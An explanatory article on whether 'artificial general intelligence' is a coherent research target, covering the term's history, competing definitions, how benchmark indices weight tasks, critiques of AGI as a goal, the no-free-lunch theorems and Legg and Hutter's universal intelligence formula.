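# Whether general intelligence is a coherent research target, and what tests for it measure

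## What "general intelligence" means in AI research

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI system that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks. Most definitions compare the system with people. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles only specific tasks, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Several large AI companies say that they exist to build AGI, and policymakers have begun to prepare for it, but researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reported that the AI community even disagrees about "whether it means anything coherent at all".

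The disagreement matters in practice because a laboratory that aims at general intelligence needs to know what the goal is to decide what to build next and to tell whether this year's system is closer to it than last year's.

### Where the term came from

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces human-level intelligence as the field's "north-star goal" back to at least the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, the document that gave artificial intelligence its name. By the end of the century, though, most systems that people called AI each solved one particular problem, such as recognising speech or filtering spam.

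The phrase "artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in print in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper by Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off a new arms race. He used the phrase for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples included managing a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He did not require such systems to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in these tasks.

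Hardly anyone noticed, and a second group arrived at the same term a few years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about ambitious AI projects and could not settle on a title. They had been calling it "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel explains that he found this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. They also considered "Strong AI", but it implied that existing programs were weak, which did not fit IBM's chess machine Deep Blue. Philosophers also used that term for the idea that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel liked the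 echo of *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from scores on mental tests. He was less happy with the word "general", since no real system would ever be totally general.

In the book *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the phrase to name a line of research, which they distinguished from ordinary AI by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, say the phrase was coined in 2001 and quote the book's definition. It calls for systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they knew nothing about when they were created. The paper also quotes Gubrud's definition but leaves out the words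 "industrial or military", a small change that removes the definition's stated use.

Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted as it has spread from technical papers to company announcements and newspapers.

### Four families of definition

One family of definitions is based on the human mind. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed that an AGI should "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To apply this definition, researchers have to decide which abilities make up adult cognition (memory, reasoning and perception are usual candidates) and compare the machine with people on each.

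Other definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't depend on how the system thinks or whether its strengths resemble a person's. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar idea earlier, in 2005. His "employment test" would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

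In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after a hundred. Chollet's measure would rank the second far higher, although the two would perform equally well in a chess tournament.

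The most abstract definitions don't refer to humans. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts and receives feedback. They expressed this definition as a formula covering every environment a computer could simulate.

There are other definitions besides these four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight and treats AGI as a family of related concepts. Some of the eight focus on one consequential ability, such as automating AI research. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, which must be a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

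Forecasts differ by decades depending on how the goal is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, by 2047, and a 50% chance of the full automation of labour by 2116.

### Doing or learning, and over what scope

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) sorts definitions of general intelligence by whether a system must do tasks out of the box or be able to learn them, and by the range of tasks required. It allows four ranges: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

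General intelligence can be defined by what a system can do or by what it can learn, and the two definitions can rank the same systems differently. Suppose one office system arrives able to draft contracts, file tax returns and answer medical questions, but cannot pick up a card game invented last week. A second arrives with none of those skills but can acquire any of them, including the card game, in an afternoon. On the day of delivery, the first system ranks higher if the definition is about doing, while the second ranks higher if it is about learning.

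Applied to the four examples, the two questions give roughly this:

| Definition | Do or learn? | Over what scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and co-authors (2025) | Do | Cognitive tasks that people can do |
| OpenAI charter (2018) | Do | Human work that has economic value |
| Chollet (2019) | Learn | A chosen range of tasks, with human-like generality as the main interest |
| Legg and Hutter (2007) | Do | Anything: all computable environments |

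The division between definitions about doing and definitions about learning is imperfect. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition requires both. Goldfeder and colleagues read Legg and Hutter as stressing ability over adaptability. That reading fits the wording, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment will seldom achieve much without first learning something about it. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves group definitions into three clusters: those about learning in open-ended settings, those that mirror human cognition, and those about economic output.

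Definitions of AGI also differ on whether physical tasks count. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which excludes physical work such as plumbing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that an earlier DeepMind framework also excludes physical tasks, without explaining why. By contrast, the coffee test of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Goldfeder and colleagues set aside the question of whether the system has any subjective experience because no engineering test could answer it.

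### The vocabulary of testing

Whichever definition of general intelligence a laboratory adopts, it needs a way to test systems against it. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark could be five hundred exam questions with an answer key, or a collection of video games scored by the number of levels completed.

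A score on five hundred questions measures performance on those questions, and using it to support a claim about intelligence requires an argument. Psychologists call the quality that a tester wants to measure, such as reasoning or intelligence, the construct. Construct validity is how well the score supports conclusions about the construct. According to Burnell and colleagues, a test can lack construct validity because its tasks fail to isolate the intended ability, or because the model may have met the test material during training. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. If he was right, the score measures intelligence by definition, and nothing outside the test could show that it is a bad test.

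To compare a system with people, researchers need a human baseline, which is the human performance they measure the system's score against. The choice of people matters because the same answers could match one group's performance and fall well short of another's. Burnell and colleagues recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work from the same instructions and with the same tools as the system. Sarma and colleagues list several definitions, one of which requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

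The last term, harness, refers to the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use. They concede that, under this approach, giving the same model better tools can make the system count as more intelligent.

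### A target, a milestone and a threshold

People also use the word AGI for different jobs, and a definition that suits one may be useless for another.

"General intelligence" can name a research target, a goal that researchers use to decide what to build next and to judge whether they are getting closer. Goertzel and Pennachin used the term this way, and so did DeepMind when it gave its long-term aim as "to solve intelligence" by developing more general and capable problem-solving systems. A target can be useful even if nobody reaches it, provided it helps researchers choose between projects.

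The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) can also name a milestone that somebody announces. That use requires a yes-or-no answer, a date, and someone with the authority to decide. The best-documented case is OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and for years their contract contained a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traces how the wording changed. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. According to documents described by the news site The Information in December 2024, the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum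 profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) stated that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

OpenAI could use the term "AGI" more freely once money no longer depended on it. When the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, he replied that the term was no longer linked to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level idea.

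Even when people agree on a milestone, they still have to decide which event counts as reaching it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

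The last use of the term is as a threshold for risk, a point at which governments or companies ought to behave differently. Gubrud's paper already used it in this way. So does a report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) on a meeting where members of Congress and security experts discussed which warning signs might show a shift towards more general and autonomous systems, and what the US government could usefully do in advance. In wargames run in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with what they took AGI to be and how much warning they expected, according to Sarma and colleagues. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoid the need to define AGI by tying stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, since a system well short of general intelligence might still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

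An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others. Someone can think human-like breadth is a poor guide to what to build and still want governments to watch for machines that could take over most jobs. Similarly, people can use a profit figure to settle a contract even if it doesn't help an engineer decide where to start.

### Conditions for a usable target

Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for AGI as a research target. The goal must be feasible, meaning that nothing in theory rules it out. It must be internally consistent, so that a definition that claims generality is general in some meaningful way. It must also be assessable, meaning that it should lead to clear subgoals and strategies and have a clear metric of progress.

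These conditions come from Goldfeder and colleagues, critics of AGI who want the field to adopt a different goal. In their table, every definition of AGI fails at least one condition. Their opposition is no reason to dismiss the list, and researchers who support AGI as a goal accept at least part of it. Burnell and colleagues, who regard AGI as a "critical milestone", begin by complaining that nobody has made clear how to measure progress towards it.

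The consistency criterion is easier to dispute, because it concerns the word "general" at least as much as the goal itself. A definition could fail it and still guide good work under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that semantics are extremely important when a whole field is choosing its goal. They argue that a mistaken idea of generality obscures how to build it and tempts researchers to settle for imitating people.

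Their reading of "assessable" also favors definitions about learning over definitions about doing. They argue that a definition about learning comes with its own metric, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition about doing requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks. A defender of the OpenAI charter could reply that measuring speed of adaptation also requires a list, because somebody has to choose the new tasks.

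## Smarter at what: why a single ranking needs a purpose

Any comparison between AI systems depends on which tasks somebody picks and how much each one counts. Critics have turned this into an objection to general intelligence as a research target. They hold that "make machines smarter" is an incomplete instruction until someone adds what the machines are for. This is the vagueness argument, and it has four steps:

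1. AI systems have different strengths, so one system can beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others.
2. To put such systems in a single order, someone has to set task weights, which fix how much each task counts when many scores become one.
3. The scores cannot supply the weights. People choose them according to what they want the systems for.
4. A ranking by intelligence therefore depends on a purpose. A laboratory that aims at "more intelligence" without naming one has not said which of two different systems it would rather build.

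Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Most of the disagreement is about the third, and about how often the situation in the second arises.

### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B take the same three tests, each with a top score of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
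| B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 | 62 |

With equal weights, B is ahead. If task 1 is programming and the person comparing the systems runs a software company, weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent make more sense, and A wins by ten points. When the other two tasks share the remaining weight evenly, the systems tie at 63 if task 1 carries 40 per cent of the total, and A leads if task 1 carries more than that.

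Equal weighting is also a choice, because its effect depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester splits task 1 into two tests and each system gets the same score on each half as it did on the whole, A averages 67.5 across the four equally weighted tests and B averages 62.5.

The scale of each test also affects the ranking. Suppose the tester keeps the three tests and equal weights but marks task 1 out of 200. A now gets 180 on it and B gets 120, so A's average rises to 90 and B's to 83.3. A has overtaken B although neither system has changed. Doubling the scale of one test has the same effect as doubling its weight.

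### Two indices and one model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis disagreed about where it ranked. Both organisations combine many benchmarks into one number.

Astra came first on Epoch's index, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Artificial Analysis listed a score of 61 for Astra at release on its page *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The firm's comparison from release day, 3 September, put Astra level with Sol and five points below Fable 5.1 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*).

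Some of this disagreement came from incomplete data. Epoch's figure for Astra was 169 two days after the release, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). At that point, Epoch had only one programming result for the model, from a run at a medium reasoning setting.

Artificial Analysis (2026) then changed its index, announcing new tests and weights on 4 September. It said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent launches, but the field was now moving too fast to wait. It revised the index again within days.

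| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| Artificial Analysis, 3 September | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Artificial Analysis, 4 September | second, 4 points above Sol | first | 4 points below Astra |
| Artificial Analysis, by 9 September | 53 | 53 | 47 |

In less than a week, Astra went from tying its predecessor to leading it by six points, and from trailing Fable 5.1 by five points to tying it.

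The published weights show that much of the change came from reweighting and replacing tests. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20 per cent of the total to GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and 14 per cent to a simulated banking test. Artificial Analysis (2026) described an August update as mainly improving the grading. Astra did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA and slipped on the banking tasks, so the old weights lowered its score. By the second September revision, Artificial Analysis had cut GDPval-AA to 10 per cent and replaced the banking test with one on business workflows, where Astra had the best score of any model. It had also adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line. Astra scored 59.1 per cent on it and Sol 39.9 per cent. At a weight of 10 per cent, that gap adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead.

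Astra gained another two points over Sol by guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 51 per cent for Astra and 92 per cent for Sol. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. This component has a weight of 5 per cent. The two components together have 15 per cent of the weight and account for about four of Astra's six points over Sol.

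The firm's reasons for the changes only partly fit the third step of the vagueness argument. It wanted tasks closer to real work, which is a purpose. It also wanted more private questions, so that companies couldn't tune their models to the test, and it dropped a science exam on which the leading models all scored too close to the top to tell apart. The last two reasons concern the quality of the measurement and would apply whatever the models were for, so they can't settle whether office work should count for more than physics. The firm's current index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the result "may not apply directly to every use case".

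The same page contains an example of the units problem. One of the tests, AA-Briefcase, produces Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To fit them into the index, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. If it divided by 1,000 instead, every Elo point would count double.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gets its weights differently, from a statistical model similar to those that examiners use to compare exam questions. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the AI models together. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Somebody still has to choose the benchmarks, and a hard task may be one that no user cares about, so the index is not a clear counterexample to the third step, even though the calculation itself requires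 no stated purpose. Epoch planned to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks "in case you disagree with our choices".

Epoch's separate scores for each field show how much the choice can matter. Astra holds the record in mathematics, at 170, but in software engineering it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. A company that wants a programmer would therefore rank Fable 5.1 above Astra, reversing their order in the overall index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two later models at the top of that index both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

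### Hanson's comparison with "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in his June 2011 essay "The Betterness Explosion". Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists it among Hanson's main pieces in a long-running debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky had warned of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine clever enough to improve its own design becomes cleverer, and so improves itself again. Hanson retold this story with "betterness" in place of "intelligence". In his version, somebody discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including theorising about betterness, until nobody can stop them.

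Hanson expected readers to find this silly. He wrote that betterness seems "mostly a concept about us and what we want", so there is little reason to expect anyone to discover a powerful theory of it. He suspected the same was true of intelligence.

Some of Hanson's readers thought "intelligence" and "betterness" were too different to compare. One pointed out that nobody expects a single mechanism to produce both a better cup of tea and a better car, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour could plausibly share one. Another suggested that a large part of being better is inductive inference, the ability to predict new cases from old ones, and that its theory doesn't depend on anything specifically human. Hanson answered that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a comprehensive theory of betterness. He said such theories could exist but were unlikely to add great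 power.

Different intellectual abilities may share a mechanism, but whether they do must be settled by evidence. If researchers found one, they would have something definite to improve, but they would still lack a complete ranking of intelligence. Similarly, a better engine improves both a lorry and a racing car, but which vehicle is better depends on whether it is needed for moving furniture or for racing.

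### The case against AGI as the field's goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) extend the objection from rankings to research policy in a position paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. It was published at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and three of its sixteen authors also wrote *Unsocial Intelligence*. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from setting good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse, though each exists without it.

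Three of the traps involve unclear words. People who all use the term AGI may believe they share a goal when they don't, which the paper calls the Illusion of Consensus. Its concern is with familiar labels that hide disagreement, not with disagreement itself. It cites an argument that disagreement about the meaning of privacy is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. The second trap, Generality Debt, is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it should do, much as programmers run up "technical debt" by leaving messy code for later. The paper lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as the variety of tasks a system can handle and the variety of data it can take in, and notes that most papers never define the word. Vague terms also damage experiments, a trap the paper calls Supercharging Bad Science. If researchers don't say beforehand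 what would count against their claim, they can present almost any result as progress. One example is a study that credited a model with "imagination" because it could link particular objects to a wider visual context.

The other traps concern who chooses the goals, and why. Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a goal as purely technical when it rests on social or ethical choices. This is close to the third step of the vagueness argument, and the paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. In a Goal Lottery, incentives or luck decide which goals researchers adopt. The paper's examples include OpenAI's emphasis on economic value and the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks. It also cites the field's decades of neglecting deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models, for reasons that turned out to be misguided. Normalized Exclusion means leaving people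 out of the choice of goals, such as affected communities, experts from other disciplines or researchers who can't afford huge amounts of computing power.

The paper recommends that researchers state their goals very specifically, that the field pursue many goals at once, and that more communities and disciplines help choose them. Pursuing many goals would mean spreading computing power more evenly across projects than now, when most of it goes to the pursuit of AGI.

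Blili-Hamelin and colleagues then respond to the view that AGI would be a good goal if researchers defined it better. They accept that a 2023 framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind arguably reduces the Illusion of Consensus by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They also do not rule out a definition that would avoid every trap. They would still drop the goal, for three reasons. First, people often adopt AGI because they want a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the words "intelligence" and "generality" promise so much that even careful researchers who use them risk feeding the hype. Third, if the field does want one overarching aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it should be to support and benefit human beings.

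The proposed replacement, "benefit human beings," needs weights at least as much as "be intelligent" does, because it leaves open which people and which benefits come first. The authors reply that established methods can check whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic deliberation could settle disputes about the common good. This at least gives people a procedure for choosing the weights.

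The paper is weaker on cause and effect, because it gives examples of bad practice near AGI research but does not measure how much of that practice the term "AGI" causes. Companies would have commercial reasons to chase high benchmark scores even if nobody had coined the term.

### Replies to the vagueness argument

Some rankings need no weights. Suppose a third system, C, scores 95, 75 and 65 on the three tasks in the worked example. It beats both A and B on every task, so it has the highest average under any set of weights, and stretching the scale of one test doesn't change that. Without specifying a purpose, a laboratory could therefore set itself the clear target of building a system that is at least as good as the last one at everything and better at something.

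In practice, few systems meet this condition, and each added test makes an exception more likely. Astra doesn't beat even its own predecessor, Sol, on every test. According to Artificial Analysis, Sol is about 45 Elo points ahead on GDPval-AA, produces better-presented documents and scores 72 per cent to Astra's 68 on one of the coding tests.

A ranking may not need complete superiority, because it could be enough for most reasonable weightings to agree. In the worked example, A leads whenever three times the weight of task 1 exceeds three times the weight of task 2 plus the weight of task 3. This holds for 37.5 per cent of the ways to divide 100 per cent among the three tasks, and B wins under almost all the rest, so the split is too close to settle much. If 99 per cent of the weightings favoured one system, few people would care about the remainder. Such agreement is more likely when systems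 that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence to physical "strength", which is a useful word because people with strong arms usually have strong legs too.

This reply works well for systems that are far apart but badly for close rivals. It also counts every weighting equally, even though some would suit no user. Extending the count to every possible task creates other problems.

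Another way to avoid choosing a purpose is to look for skills that serve nearly all of them. Yudkowsky's 2013 MIRI report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes one agent that wants to build a civilisation across the galaxies and another that wants to fill space with giant cheesecakes. Both would do better with more energy, more matter and a greater ability to solve problems. By the same reasoning, learning and planning should get a large weight under almost any purpose, so a laboratory with no particular product in mind has good reason to work on them.

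The two agents could still disagree about how much planning to give up for faster learning. Yudkowsky's own definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also leaves the purpose open. By optimisation he means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, and the definition doesn't specify whose.

Yudkowsky also thought that a precise definition could wait. He imagined early scientists asking why fire is hot. If someone demands an exact definition of "fire", they can point to the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks, because a proper definition is part of the answer they are looking for. MIRI returned to the subject in August 2013, writing that one of the most common objections it heard was that AGI is "ill-defined".

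Defining intelligence by pointing to examples works as long as people agree on the examples. Nearly everyone would agree that a person is more generally intelligent than a chess program, and for a long time the field may have needed no finer comparison, but it needs one now to say whether Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1. Yudkowsky also used the word for a different purpose, which was to study how quickly a machine might improve itself. The machines he had in mind would be so powerful that it would hardly matter whether anyone called them intelligent. His use of the word doesn't help an engineer choose between two ways of training next year's model.

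In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended rough goals by comparing them to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The direction is clear from far away, and it becomes hard to say where the Bay Area begins only when you get close. Similarly, Epoch AI's overall index gives a clear ranking when models are far apart, but the order of close models can depend on the task. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130. Astra scores 36 points higher, and it is hard to think of a use for which anyone would prefer the older model's abilities. Fable 5.1 scores two points below Astra on the overall index but ahead of it on the software engineering index.

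Irving's comparison assumes that the places people want to reach all lie in roughly the same direction. From New York, that is true of San Francisco and San Jose, but Seattle and San Diego are at opposite ends of the West Coast. If getting better at mathematics and getting better at housework require different research, "head west" is too vague even when both goals are still far away.

The replies defeat the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing without a purpose. Large differences between systems often hold up under any sensible weights, and a laboratory that can improve every ability at once doesn't need to choose between them. But the vagueness argument still applies to close comparisons and to trade-offs, which engineers face all the time. On the GDPval-AA tasks, Astra averaged 24 turns (rounds of work) to Sol's 45 and got a lower rating. Across the whole index, Astra matched Fable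 5.1 at about 40 per cent of the cost. A customer who needs thousands of routine reports may well prefer a model like Astra, while one who needs a single excellent report may not. Planning to increase general intelligence doesn't settle which of these customers OpenAI should build for.

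## Averaging over every possible task: no free lunch and the universal intelligence formula

If any selection of tasks reflects a purpose, a tester can avoid choosing a purpose by counting every possible task. If all tasks count equally, every system gets the same score. Giving simpler tasks more weight makes the scores differ, but the ranking can depend on how the tester measures simplicity.

### Counting every task equally

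The no-free-lunch theorem implies that all systems tie when their performance is averaged over every possible task. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved it for programs that learn from labelled examples. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a version for programs that search for the best of many options.

Suppose three pictures each have a correct label of 0 or 1. There are eight possible answer keys, from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1. A program is given the first two labels and has to predict the third. If the first two are 0 and 0, the only possible keys are 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, which differ only in the third label. Either prediction is therefore right under one key and wrong under the other. The same happens after any other pair of labels. Averaged over all eight keys, every program gets 50 per cent, whether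 it looks for patterns, guesses at random or always predicts that a pattern will break.

According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, the 1996 proof assumes that the labels contain no random errors and that the score is the share of wrong answers on unseen inputs. Excluding seen inputs matters because a program that memorises the labels of the first two pictures will do better on those pictures than one that forgets them.

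In the search version, a program looks through a finite list of options, each with a hidden value. Wolpert and Macready count how many options it inspects and ignore how long it takes to choose them. Hill climbing, which keeps moving to better neighbouring options, finds high values no faster than random search when results are averaged over every possible assignment of values. If it beats random search on some problems, it loses by the same total amount on the rest. Wolpert and Macready therefore warn against generalising from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems, as people often do with benchmarks.

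Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists who have the same data and the same collection of learning programs. The first tests each program on data held back from training and uses the one with the fewest errors, a standard procedure called cross-validation. The second runs the same test but uses the program with the most errors. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first.

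These ties depend on the equal weights. Suppose the key 0, 0, 0 has a probability of one half and the other seven keys have 1/14 each. After the program sees 0 and 0, the two remaining keys have probabilities of 7/14 and 1/14, so the chance of another 0 is 7/8. A program that predicts 0 after this pair, and guesses at random after any other, is now right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for one that predicts 1 after this pair and guesses at random after the others.

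But unequal weights can favour either program. If the key 0, 0, 1 gets the probability of one half instead, the two programs swap scores. Wolpert makes this point in reply to people who dismiss the theorem because real problems are not all equally likely. He accepts that they may not be, but says this alone is no reason to prefer one program to another. Anyone who defends a particular program also has to argue that it suits the likely problems.

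Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if all the problems in a set are equally likely, search methods tie on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values in any of its problems produces a problem that is also in the set. A set that contains 0, 0, 1 must also contain 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. With three options and values of 0 or 1, only 15 of the 255 possible sets meet this condition, and in larger cases the share is negligible. Igel and Toussaint think the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it. In many real problems, for example, neighbouring options have similar values, and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

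### Weighting tasks by simplicity

There are infinitely many environments that a computer could simulate, so nobody can give them all the same positive weight and still get a total of 100 per cent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, count all of them but give simpler ones more weight. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent.
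- μ (mu) is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a game, a puzzle or a simulated world.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to copy it out.
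- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers followed by 58. An IQ test marks 10 as correct, so it rewards a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

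Edmonds argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply because they had not weighted all environments equally.

The formula ranks very simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue scores below even the basic table-keeper because it can play only chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know where to place people, but they suggested that humans, whose brains largely serve to process information from human senses, might not score very high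 compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

The formula's weights do not depend on what anyone wants, which is also their weakness as a guide to research. Chess adds little to Deep Blue's score because its rules take many bits to write down. Tax law and hospital care would take many more, so skill at either adds almost nothing by itself. A laboratory could therefore raise its system's universal intelligence score a good deal without making the system noticeably more useful to customers.

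### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In the formula, a reference machine determines that language. It is the particular universal computer that runs the programs. Suppose agents P and Q earn the same reward in every environment except X and Y. P earns 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y, while Q earns 0.4 in X and 0.9 in Y.

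| Reference machine | Complexity of X | Complexity of Y | P's score from X and Y | Q's score from X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits (weight 1/8) | 5 bits (weight 1/32) | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Second | 5 bits (weight 1/32) | 3 bits (weight 1/8) | 0.050 | 0.125 |

P wins on the first machine and Q on the second, although neither agent has changed.

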